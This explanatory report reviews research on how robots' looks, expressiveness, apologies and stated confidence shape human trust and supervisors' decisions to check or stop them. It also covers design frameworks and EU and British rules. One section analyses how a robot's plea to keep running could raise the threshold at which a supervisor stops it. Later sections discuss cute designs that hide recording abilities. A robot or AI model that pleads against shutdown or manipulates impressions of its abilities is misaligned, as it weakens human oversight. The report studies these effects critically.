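People might also hesitate to stop a silent robot if its body made them feel sorry for it. *Feeling with a robot* describes an online test of this in which 180 people solved a puzzle by copying moves from a video. Half watched Pepper, a humanoid, and half watched Panda, an industrial arm. The researchers also described the robot either as a character called Charlie with a life story or as equipment. Afterwards, people could write in a guestbook for the robot, sign a petition to get it a new sensor, or just finish.

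Of the 90 people who saw Pepper, 59 signed the guestbook or the petition, compared with 52 of the 90 who saw Panda. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the effect of the description. Appearance also had no significant effect on people's answers to the main empathy questionnaire. Pepper scored higher on six of the questions, but the researchers grouped those six only after seeing the data. People's general tendency to anthropomorphize technology predicted their empathy better, though it explained only about 10 percent of the variation.

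Nothing bad happened to either robot, so people had little reason to feel sorry for them. In an earlier study by Riek and colleagues, people watched film clips of robots being shouted at or pushed, and felt sorrier for the more human-looking ones. A human-like body may therefore matter more when a robot seems to be suffering. But Nijssen and colleagues found that people were less willing to sacrifice a robot in an imaginary dilemma if the researchers had described it in human terms, whatever it looked like.

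People also become attached to robots that look nothing like a person. One bomb-disposal soldier called his tracked Talon robot Elly and coaxed it along as he drove it. Some people grieve when their robot vacuum cleaner needs repair. These attachments probably come from using the robots, and a mechanical appearance wouldn't prevent them.

### How a plea could change a decision to stop

A supervisor's decision to stop a robot can follow much the same rule as the decision to check it. The supervisor should stop the robot when

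chance of harm × loss if it happens > cost of stopping.

Suppose the harm would lose 100 units of value and stopping the robot would lose 3. The supervisor should stop it whenever the chance of harm is above 3 percent. If the robot's plea to continue makes stopping feel like a loss of 5 units, the supervisor will stop it only when the chance is above 5 percent. A supervisor who correctly puts the chance at 4 percent will then let the robot carry on. Their trust in the robot hasn't changed, so a trust questionnaire wouldn't detect the problem.

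A shorter delay can matter too. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, the robot's objection delayed people by about 5 seconds. A robot walking at 0.5 metres per second would cover about 2.5 metres in that time, which could be enough to reach someone. But nobody in the experiment was in danger, and a supervisor who saw a robot heading for a colleague would probably not hesitate out of concern for the robot. Hesitation is more likely when the danger is unclear, such as when a robot has started to wander but might correct itself.

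Pressing a stop button is usually less final than erasing a robot's personality, so supervisors may hesitate less than Bartneck's participants did. With a two-legged robot, though, some hesitation is reasonable, because cutting the power can make it fall on someone. That danger is the same whether or not the robot has a face or begs to stay on.

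## Does experience with the robot correct the first impression?

People soon adjust their trust when they see a robot fail often. In most experiments, the robot's looks have little detectable effect on how far trust falls after a fault, although a few results suggest that a face or lively gestures make it fall further. Supervisors of reliable robots learn more slowly, because they may go weeks without seeing a failure that could correct their first impression.

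### What could happen to a first impression

Suppose two robots do identical work, but supervisors initially trust the one with a face more. If supervisors simply learn from what they see, they should end up trusting both equally. The model behind the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues predicts this, because a face doesn't help anyone predict failures.

The face could instead reduce the loss of trust by making people more forgiving of the robot's mistakes. In 2016, de Visser and colleagues called this "trust resilience". A student project from the same year gave the idea some support. According to Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016), an expressive assistant robot was likely to win more trust even if it made mistakes. But the project also found that people might lie to the robot to spare its feelings, so they may also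 rate it too generously on a questionnaire. In another experiment, described in the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), people noticed a robot's mistakes but liked it more than one that performed perfectly, though they may not have wanted to rely on it.

The face could also deepen the loss by raising expectations that the robot then fails to meet. A bigger fall in trust isn't enough to show this, as these invented scores out of 100 illustrate:

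| Robot | Trust before a fault | Trust after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| With a face, if looks stop mattering | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| With a face, if it cushions the loss | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| With a face, if it deepens the loss | 80 | 45 | 35 |

In the second row, trust falls further than it does for the plain robot only because it started too high. An experiment would show that the face made the loss of trust worse only if participants ended up trusting the robot with the face less than the plain one.

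### A lively Pepper and a motionless one

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, including de Visser, ran the most detailed test so far in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026). Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper. For half of them, it made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" while listening, and for the rest it stayed still. Both versions had the same body and followed the same script, so the experiment tested expressive behaviour, not body shape.

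Each man had three sessions with the robot, which behaved well in the first two. Each session began with four minutes of small talk about topics like travel or superpowers. Next, the man imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and the robot argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, listened to the robot's critique and could then revise his ranking. In the third session, the robot interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

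The errors reduced the robot's influence, which the researchers measured by how often men changed a decision to match its suggestion. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Men also reported much less trust in both versions of the robot. But loss of trust may explain only part of the fall in influence, because an illogical argument should persuade fewer people even if they trust the speaker just as much.

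The researchers also looked for changes the men might not report. They used a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain and saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people monitor uncertainty and notice broken norms, and in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps them work out what someone else intends. Activity in the two regions also became more closely linked. The researchers didn't see this pattern with the motionless robot.

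Oxytocin rose during the errors too, although trust was falling. With the expressive robot, men with more of the hormone trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Members of the team interpret the hormone as a sign of suspicion in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). They think people treated the expressive robot's errors as a breach of manners and the still robot's errors as a malfunction.

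That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The analyses linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and influence were exploratory and can't show that one caused the next. With about 25 men per version, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a similar but weaker link with the motionless robot. Brain activity is also ambiguous. In other experiments for his dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) found that activity at the front of the brain rose when people worked on mental tasks with a robot that performed well.

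In the main experiment, the faulty session always came last, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the changes. Topoglu and colleagues also ran checks in which the order varied, and found small effects in the same direction.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive version fell faster and further. But Drexel University reports that trust fell sharply for both versions, with the difference that only trust in the expressive one predicted what people did next. Ayaz and colleagues also say the versions differed in how people's brains handled the errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expressiveness didn't protect Pepper from losing trust, but only indirect evidence that it made the loss worse.

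A closer link between trust and behaviour may help oversight, because a supervisor who loses trust in a faulty robot ought to rely on it less, and people did this more consistently with the lively Pepper. But the errors were all conversational, and a supervisor may not take a physical error, such as a dropped basket, personally. All the participants were young men and, as in many such experiments, a hidden operator controlled the robot. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, note that researchers rarely study how trust forms with a robot that acts entirely on its own.

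### Does it matter what kind of mistake the robot makes?

Studies of industrial robots give a better idea of how people react to faults in physical work. Onnasch and Hildebrandt found that trust behaviour fell more steeply when a failing robot had eyes. The eyes had made no significant difference before the failure, so they seem more likely to have worsened the loss of trust than to have inflated a first impression that the failure then corrected.

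Roesler and Onnasch didn't find the same pattern when their Sawyer arm handed people boxes of Lego with a wrong brick in two of the last eight. The averages below combine the version that had eyes and was called Tom with the plain one:

| Average rating (0 to 100) | Before starting | After 8 correct boxes | After 8 more boxes, 2 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 74 | 80 | 73 |
| Reliability | 81 | 84 | 71 |

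Two faults cancelled everything the robot had gained from eight correct boxes. Over the session, the robot got 14 of the 16 boxes (88 percent) right, so people ended up rating its reliability well below its record.

The experiment also tested whether people forgive a mistake they might have made themselves. For some participants, the wrong brick was light grey instead of dark grey, while for others it was pink, which anyone inspecting the box should have noticed. According to the "easy-error" hypothesis from older automation research, people lose more trust when a machine fails at something they find easy. The researchers expected the pink brick to be especially damaging when the robot had eyes, because people would expect it to see as they do. Neither the colour nor the eyes detectably affected how far trust fell, but each combination of design and fault had only about 11 participants, so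 the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

A later experiment, *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023), gave 51 people a job more like a supervisor's. A Panda robot arm pointed out each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Participants moved the disks as directed, compared each step with a printed solution and pressed a mock emergency button if the robot made a mistake. The robot made one mistake, either a wrong move that the rules allowed or one that broke them.

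After that one error, average trust fell from 85 to 64 out of 100, and the robot's reliability rating fell from 94 to 66. The robot had already guided people through three four-disk towers without a fault. Each tower takes at least 15 moves, so people had seen at least 45 correct moves before the wrong one, a success rate of about 98 percent or better. If they meant their ratings as success rates, they now badly underestimated the robot, but they may only have meant that it now needed watching.

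The written instructions described the robot as either a colleague called Paul or a tool called PR-5. The name and description had no significant effect on trust, before or after the error. But people found Paul easier to understand, rating its transparency 3.0 out of 4 compared with 2.6 for PR-5, although both moved the same way. A supervisor who wrongly believes they understand a robot might look for the mistakes a person would make and miss the ones a robot makes. The result needs repeating, because the sample was smaller than planned and participants didn't see Paul as significantly more human-like than PR-5.

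Not every fault lowers trust. Roesler and Onnasch describe an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which one or two errors by an industrial robot had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found it. Sarkar and colleagues attributed this mainly to the difficult task and complex environment. If they are right, real faults may correct first impressions less than laboratory faults do, because a busy supervisor is more likely to overlook the real ones.

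### Can an apology restore trust?

People seem to appreciate it when a robot's spoken apology suits their mood. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), 40 people assembled bags of sweets from items that a wheeled service robot brought them. On two of its three runs, the robot stopped too far away and had to deliver the items again. After one of these failures, it gave a fixed apology for the delay. After the other, software described the person's expression from video and adapted the wording, so someone who had laughed at the mistake heard "What a wonderful laugh!" before the apology.

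Of the 40 people, 31 preferred the adapted apology, and some called it "sincere". But it didn't protect trust, which was about 0.3 points lower out of 5 after either apology than after the run without a mistake, though the estimates were imprecise. Participants blamed the failed deliveries for their loss of trust. One found the repeated apology "very disrespectful". The faultless run always came first, and the robot never failed without apologising, so the experiment can't show whether a plain apology is better than none.

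*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a store in the other. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People then regained 44 percent of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38 percent in the counting task.

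Most of the recovery was in ratings of how well the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This is fairly reassuring, because the robot had just communicated clearly but had done nothing to show that it could now carry or count bricks.

For a supervisor, whether anyone has fixed the fault matters more than whether the robot apologized. If a worn gripper made the robot drop something, an apology doesn't make another drop less likely, and a supervisor who stops checking because the robot sounded sorry is trusting it too much. Restoring trust is useful only when it has fallen further than the fault justified, as it may have in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. Even then, the robot's success rate would be a better reason to trust it again than its sad expression.

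### What happens over days, weeks and months?

Most of these experiments lasted from about half an hour to a few hours, but Topoglu had people work with a robot over four consecutive days, during which it changed from performing well to making errors or the reverse. People who met the faulty version first reported more rapport with the good one when they switched to it. People who started with the good version showed less activity at the front of the brain when they switched to the faulty one. They may have been paying less attention because they expected it to do well, but the brain measure alone can't confirm this. The results suggest that early experience of a robot's performance can affect how people react to it later, just as its looks might.

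Recent work at the University of Potsdam also emphasises experience over appearance. Zimmermann (2026) announced it in *Beginn einer wundervollen Freundschaft*, under a headline describing interaction as decisive for whether people accept robots. But someone could come to accept a robot through weeks of pleasant contact without learning how often it fails, so acceptance doesn't show that they judge it accurately.

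Over months, the novelty of an unusual face or gait will probably wear off, weakening any effect it had, whether people first found it charming or eerie. A long run of uneventful work should also raise trust and reduce checking. In the cat-feeding game by Ullrich and colleagues, this happened within four imaginary weeks, shortly before the robot failed. Trust based on a robot's record is better founded than trust based on its face, but it can still rise too high. There is little direct evidence of how either change affects working supervisors.

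### Why rare failures teach a supervisor so little

A robot that fails once in 1,000 actions has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 actions without a failure (0.999 to the power of 100). A robot that fails once in 100 actions still has about a 37 percent chance. The better robot is therefore only about two and a half times as likely to complete 100 actions without a failure.

Suppose two supervisors know that their new robot fails either once in 1,000 actions or once in 100, but not which. The first likes the look of it and is 90 percent sure that it is the better kind. The second finds it unsettling and is only 10 percent sure. If both watch the same clean run and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5 for every 100 clean actions, their confidence changes like this:

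| Clean actions observed | Impressed supervisor | Wary supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 96% | 22% |
| 300 | 99% | 63% |
| 500 | more than 99% | 91% |

Experience corrects the first impression, but it takes several hundred observations. If a robot makes 480 carries a shift, someone who inspects every carry would see 500 in just over one shift, while a supervisor who inspects one in ten would need more than ten shifts.

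A failure is much more informative than a success. The worse robot is ten times as likely to fail as the better one, so a single failure should cancel out about 250 clean actions. If the impressed supervisor saw the robot fail on its first action, their confidence should drop from 90 percent to 47 percent. People who lose a lot of trust after one fault may therefore not be overreacting.

The supervisors also decide how much evidence they collect. Suppose a missed failure causes a loss of 1,000 units and a check uses 3. Without checks, the expected loss per action is 1 unit with the better robot and 10 with the worse one. Under the checking rule, checking is therefore worthwhile only while the supervisor is less than about 78 percent sure that the robot is the better kind. The impressed supervisor is already 90 percent sure and so never checks, while the wary supervisor checks every action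 at first and stops after about 380 without a failure.

If the robot is the worse kind, the wary supervisor will probably find a failure within the first hundred or so checks. The impressed supervisor loses an average of 7 units more per carry than checking would have used, or 3,360 over a shift of 480 carries, and may not find out why. The supervisor would notice a basket crashing to the floor even without checking, but might not learn of a cracked part inside the basket until it reaches a customer.

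Under-trust is therefore easier to correct than over-trust, as long as the wary supervisor keeps the robot running. A supervisor who switches it off learns nothing more about it, much like the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The checking rule also leaves out the value of what the supervisor learns from each check. A supervisor who accounted for this would check any new robot often at first, however capable it looked.

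Experience can also go out of date. A software update or a new kind of basket can change how often a robot fails, so thousands of earlier carries become less useful for predicting the next one. The robot's appearance doesn't change, so it gives the supervisor no reason to start checking again.

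## Can a robot be designed to look as capable as it is?

Designers can match a robot's looks to its abilities only roughly. They can leave the eyes off a robot that can't see, but no body shape shows whether a robot fails once in 20 attempts or once in 1,000. Supervisors have to learn the failure rate from the robot's record or from someone who knows the robot. Researchers disagree about how much a robot's looks matter, and the best evidence so far favours telling people the robot's confidence level directly.

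### Should a robot's looks match or understate its abilities?

Pagliarani and colleagues argue in their October 2026 framework for trustworthy robots that designers should fit a robot's appearance to its role and abilities instead of making it as appealing as possible. They would rather set expectations too low than too high. They call trust that comes from appearance "borrowed, not earned", because large eyes or a soft surface can lead people to trust a robot before it has done anything.

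They also argue that overestimating a robot is worse than underestimating it, since overestimating can lead to an unexpected collision, while underestimating only leaves useful abilities unused. The checking rule from the first section gives this some support. If a missed failure loses 100 units and a check uses 3, a supervisor who underestimates the robot wastes at most 3 units per action, while one who overestimates it can lose up to 97 units more by not checking. But this calculation leaves out supervisors who switch the robot off altogether.

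The framework is based on earlier studies, most of which show only that appearance and publicity affect attitudes. In one, people found cuter robot faces more trustworthy. In another, people who had seen more fictional robots expected more of real ones.

In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) raised or lowered 24 people's expectations of a robot pet, either the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. People with lower expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot's competence higher. The researchers had considered that higher expectations might instead lead to higher ratings, since people often see what they expect to see.

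The experiment had about six people for each combination of robot and expectation, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. A higher competence rating also isn't necessarily more accurate, since someone pleasantly surprised by a robot may then overestimate it. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to check a robot's work.

### Does a human form help people anticipate a robot?

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, see more value in a human shape. People already know how to interpret a turned head or an outstretched arm, so a robot with a similar body can use the same signals. It can also use stairs, doors and tools made for people. They think a robot doesn't need a realistic face as long as its posture, gaze and approach make its intentions clear.

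The framework Liu and colleagues published in February 2026 has four "pillars". The physical pillar covers the body and sensors, and the cognitive pillar covers how the robot makes decisions and recognises its limits. The social pillar covers how it coordinates with people, and the ethical pillar covers safety, privacy, accountability and fairness. Appearance belongs mainly to the social pillar, where they also want a robot's looks to match its ability. They expect people to assume that an adult-sized humanoid has adult competence, and to see a small, childlike one as less competent but more approachable.

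One of their recommendations would make a robot's appearance more accurate by changing what it can do. They advise prioritizing forward-facing cameras at about human eye height, on a neck that can turn. If the robot sees mainly what its head is facing, a person standing behind it is right to assume it hasn't seen them. A robot with cameras all round might be safer, though, even if its head misleads people about what it can see.

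Liu and colleagues have little direct evidence that a human form helps people anticipate a robot. To demonstrate their framework, they test a humanoid's control software against Fitts' law, which describes how people take longer to reach small or distant targets. This test evaluates the robot's movement but doesn't measure whether onlookers can predict it. The experiments on legibility show that a well-chosen reach reveals its goal sooner, but a robot needs only an arm for that, without legs or a face. The claim that a human form helps people accept a robot has more support, since human-like robots tend to get better ratings.

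They also describe a backlash against very lifelike robots. Sophia, a robot with an expressive face, led the public to mistake simple scripts for high intelligence, and they say the resulting loss of trust forced the industry towards more stylised designs. That may partly explain the shift, but a blank panel is also cheaper and easier to maintain than a moving face.

### Does clear communication matter more than looks?

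A third position is that a robot's looks matter little once it communicates how reliable it is. The periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues supports this, as does *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), which varied both appearance and communication.

Sixty-one students at a US military school each completed eight simulated missions, with a different version of a scout robot each time. The robot surveyed 15 buildings and reported each one as safe or dangerous, and the student decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Entering a dangerous building without the gear added three minutes to the mission. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds, so doing so at every building would have used up all ten minutes allowed.

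The robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings. It looked like either a dog or an ordinary wheeled robot, and in half of the missions it added a statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

| | No confidence given | Confidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot's recommendation | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Made the correct decision | 69% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
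| Identified the robot's faulty part | 41% | 28% |

Always following the robot would have been right 80 percent of the time. Students did worse than that without the confidence statements and better with them. If a decision counted as correct only when it matched the true state of the building, the averages imply that students without the statements followed nearly all of the robot's wrong advice and about 86 percent of its right advice, while students with the statements followed roughly 35 percent of the wrong advice and 90 percent of the right.

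Trust and reliance also moved in opposite directions. Students trusted the robot more when it stated its confidence, but they followed it less often.

After the first mission, students trusted the dog-like robot less than the wheeled one, with scores of 3.58 and 4.39. From the second mission on, appearance made no significant difference to trust, and it never had a detectable effect on whether students followed the robot's advice. Having the robot admit each mistake and promise to learn from it had no significant overall effect either.

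The confidence statements worked partly because the robot's faulty sensor sometimes disagreed with the others, which lowered its stated confidence when it was wrong. The statements would not have helped if that confidence had stayed the same. But students who heard them were worse at working out which part was faulty, perhaps because they no longer needed to think about it. That could matter to a supervisor who has to report faults as well as avoid their effects.

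Both robots were pictures on a screen, and neither was a humanoid, so the experiment can't rule out a larger effect from a full-size body. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) suggests that a robot's body and style of interaction may determine whether an explanation helps. In that study, explanations after a failure barely changed people's attitudes to the humanoid Pepper. But the study measured attitudes, and Wang and colleagues' results show that these can differ greatly from people's decisions.

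These positions conflict less if they apply to different people. A supervisor who works with a robot every day can learn what its signals mean, so clear communication should soon matter more than its looks. A bystander who meets it once in a corridor may have to judge it only by its looks and movement.

### Movement that shows what a robot can't do

When a robot stops because it can't do something, people have to guess what it was trying to do. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed movements that show both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining, then lowers it more slowly. It repeats the movement twice.

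The software calculates the movement from what the hand would have done if the task had been possible. The hand has to stay where it is, so the elbow, shoulder and base imitate it instead. For each of these parts, the software calculates

score = distance the part moves × distance the hand would have moved × (cos θ)*ᵏ*

where θ is the angle between the two directions. It then looks for a smooth, collision-free movement with a high total score. A larger *k* penalises movement in the wrong direction more heavily. With *k* = 3, the value used for the test videos, a part that moves 30 degrees off course gets about 65 percent of the full score, and one that moves 60 degrees off course gets only 12.5 percent.

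The researchers showed 120 people online videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that wouldn't move. Half saw the calculated movements, and the rest saw the robot repeat the failed action, for example by reaching for a cup, gripping it and backing away. Of those who saw the calculated movements, 95 percent correctly picked the robot's goal from four options, compared with 60 percent of those who saw the repeated failures. The first group was also better at identifying why the robot had failed.

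People rated the robot with the calculated movements as more trustworthy and were more willing to work with it, even though it had failed just as completely. This is fine if they trusted it to show when it was stuck, but a problem if they also thought it was stronger or more skilful. The experiment didn't test what they expected it to manage next.

The method also works only when the robot detects that it can't move its hand any further. Kwon and colleagues note that the method can't express failures of grip or perception. Those are the failures a supervisor most needs to catch, but a robot that is about to drop a basket or has missed a person usually doesn't detect that anything is wrong.

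### Practice sessions and shared signals

Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", in which new users encounter a robot's limits in a structured first session before using it unsupervised. They compare this with partly automated cars, whose drivers tend to discover the limits by watching the system fail during their first few drives. They don't report testing onboarding with robots.

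Staging failures during training suits reliable robots particularly well, because a supervisor might otherwise wait weeks to see one fail. A trainer could show in ten minutes that a robot mistakes reflections for objects or can't grip a wet basket. But staged failures could distort people's estimates of how reliable the robot is. If a trainer arranges for five of 20 attempts to fail, people see a 75 percent success rate even if the robot normally succeeds 98 percent of the time. The session should therefore show what the failures look like, and the trainer should give the normal failure rate separately.

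Onboarding, like any experience with a robot, goes out of date when the software changes, and it doesn't reach bystanders. To help bystanders, Pagliarani and colleagues want makers to agree on a common set of signals for abilities and limits, as countries have done for traffic, so that people who have learned one robot's signal for poor visibility would recognise it on another. They argue that home robots currently share only a visual style borrowed from fiction and anime, which conveys warmth and competence but not limitations.

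The industry panel that Li and colleagues summarise also favours standard signals, and suggests starting from existing icons, such as the US military's map symbols, to reduce training costs. In public places, the panel suggests that robots rely on body movement rather than lights and buzzers. Pagliarani and colleagues likewise want robots to communicate mainly through movement. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with Spot, however, text helped people predict the robot's next action far better than its body movements did. Movement still has an advantage for people who can't read the display or don't speak its language.

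A common signal would be useful only if it meant the same thing on every robot. This is easy to define for stated confidence. When a robot reports that it is 80 percent sure, it should be right about 80 percent of the time, and a testing laboratory could check that from the robot's records.

### Measuring the gap between expectation and ability

Pagliarani and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether people have the right idea of a robot. Researchers would ask users to estimate its limits, such as how often it succeeds or how far it can sense, and compare the answers with test results:

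gap = what users think the robot can do − what it can do.

If users expect a robot to succeed at 90 percent of its grasps and it succeeds at 70 percent, the gap is +20 percentage points. A positive gap means users overestimated the robot, and a negative gap means they underestimated it. The researchers would report overestimates and underestimates separately because the two can cancel out in an average. If half the users expected 90 percent and half expected 50 percent, the average gap would be zero even though every user was wrong by 20 points.

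In the same sessions, researchers would record how often people override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily or pull away to protect themselves. Suppose the users who expected 90 percent of grasps to succeed step in on 10 out of 100. About 30 grasps fail, so at least about 20 failures go uncorrected. If these users stepped in on every failed grasp, their overestimate would do little harm to oversight.

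This clearly improves on asking how trustworthy a robot seems, because it gives researchers something to compare people's answers with. It is still only a proposal, and the researchers behind it haven't published any such measurements. The robot also has to be tested in the conditions where people will use it, since one that grasps 70 percent of objects in a laboratory may grasp far fewer in a kitchen.

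A small gap between perceived and actual reliability can also do more harm than a large one. With the costs from the first section, a supervisor should check any robot that is less than 97 percent reliable. A supervisor who thinks a 70 percent reliable robot is 90 percent reliable still checks every action, so the 20-point error does no harm. But a 3-point error, such as thinking a 95 percent reliable robot is 98 percent reliable, leads the supervisor to stop checking a robot that still needs it. Researchers would need to report how close users' estimates are to the point at which users should change what they do.

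### Is cuteness a manipulative design?

Companies have a reason to make robots look friendly and capable, because buyers usually see a robot's face and a promotional video before they see its failure rate. Pagliarani and colleagues say that makers of home robots are now producing overestimation "at scale" through expressive faces, plush surfaces and carefully chosen demonstrations. They note that commercial incentives reward adoption, engagement and apparent ability.

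Companies also have some incentive not to make a robot look more capable than it is. Brooks argues that customers judge what a robot can do from its appearance, and don't come back if it disappoints them. This should restrain a company that rents robots by the month more than one that sells them outright, though it restrains neither if customers never discover the problem.

Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell have called cuteness in home robots a "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices against their own interests. Their article in The Conversation, *Super cute home robots are coming*, explains that cute robots look weak and in need of protection, which makes their owners feel in charge. The researchers studied robots including Jibo and Kuri, and found that designers had deliberately limited all of them by leaving out limbs, speech or the ability to move. Yet home robots of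 this kind have cameras and microphones, recognise family members and connect to the internet.

If Lacey and Caudwell are right, a robot that looks less capable than it is can mislead people as much as one that looks more capable than it is. An owner who sees a robot as a helpless pet may underestimate how much it records. Setting low expectations therefore makes sense for abilities that people rely on, such as gripping or noticing obstacles, but not for abilities that can be used against them.

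Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, raised a related concern in a Washington Post article in June 2026. According to the lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), his main concern is that "someone else designed and controls" the robot, however adorable it is.

Some roboticists defend cuteness as a way to get people to try something useful. Brian Scassellati, who designs educational robots for children, told The Next Web (2018) that his team makes them cute so that children will want to play with them. The same article describes patients who had weight-loss robots at home for two months. By the time the company came to collect the robots, patients had given them names, hats and scarves and didn't want to part with them. A patient who likes the robot may well stick to the programme for longer, but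 the attachment would also make it harder to give up a robot that didn't work.

The charge of manipulation is strongest when a cute design hides something that would have changed the owner's decision. Aroyo and colleagues argue that robots can deceive through negligence as well as intent, and that designers should counteract human traits that people wrongly attribute to a robot. A maker could do this and keep the round face, for example by adding the visible recording light that Liu and colleagues recommend. The evidence that cuteness misleads people is still mostly about impressions, and it doesn't show that owners of cute robots share more data or check the robots' work less.

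### Which rules address a robot's appearance?

Most of the relevant rules deal with oversight or physical safety and say little about how a robot looks:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Does it address appearance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet in application | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Law, applies from January 2027 | Indirectly, through stress and communication |
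| ISO 25785-1 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Not in its published summary |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary guidance | Yes |
| IEEE humanoid study group | Recommendations for future standards | Indirectly, through human–robot interaction |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. A misleading face could make all of this harder, but the article doesn't mention appearance. A maker might try to satisfy the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual.

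The EU has also postponed these requirements through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review lists machinery among those products. The amendment also changed how the AI Act overlaps with laws for particular sectors (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), so a robot maker can't assume that Article 14 will apply directly to its product.

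The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to FEES's *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*. Its ergonomics clause, as reproduced by Certifico, requires makers to reduce the operator's "physical and psychological stress" to the minimum possible. The clause could cover a robot that frightened its operator by looming over them, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous robot that looked reassuring, because that robot would cause no stress.

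Makers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". That is good for operators, but it is hard to reconcile with having them watch a reliable robot for rare failures. For machines that learn and act with some autonomy, the clause also calls for designs that, where relevant, respond appropriately to people, including through gestures and facial expressions, and communicate what the machine is about to do. It doesn't address whether an expressive face exaggerates the robot's abilities. According to a recital in the official text on EUR-Lex, makers should also allow for consumers' lack of professional knowledge, which might support an argument against misleading designs.

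ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that have to keep balancing, including those with two or four legs. ISO lists it as a committee draft. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the amusement park in Xinjiang where a humanoid kicked a child. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely.

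The IEEE, an engineering association, set up a study group to work out which new standards humanoid robots need. The group's 2025 report focused on classifying the robots, keeping them stable and making their interaction with people safe. The expectations raised by a human shape fall under safe interaction, but the group only recommends what future standards should cover.

BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, deals with appearance most directly. Its first edition, from 2016, lists deception and anthropomorphism as ethical hazards and advises designers not to make robots human-like without good reason. BSI, the British standards body, revised the guide in 2023. The guide is voluntary, so it doesn't prevent a company from giving a robot eyes that can't see.
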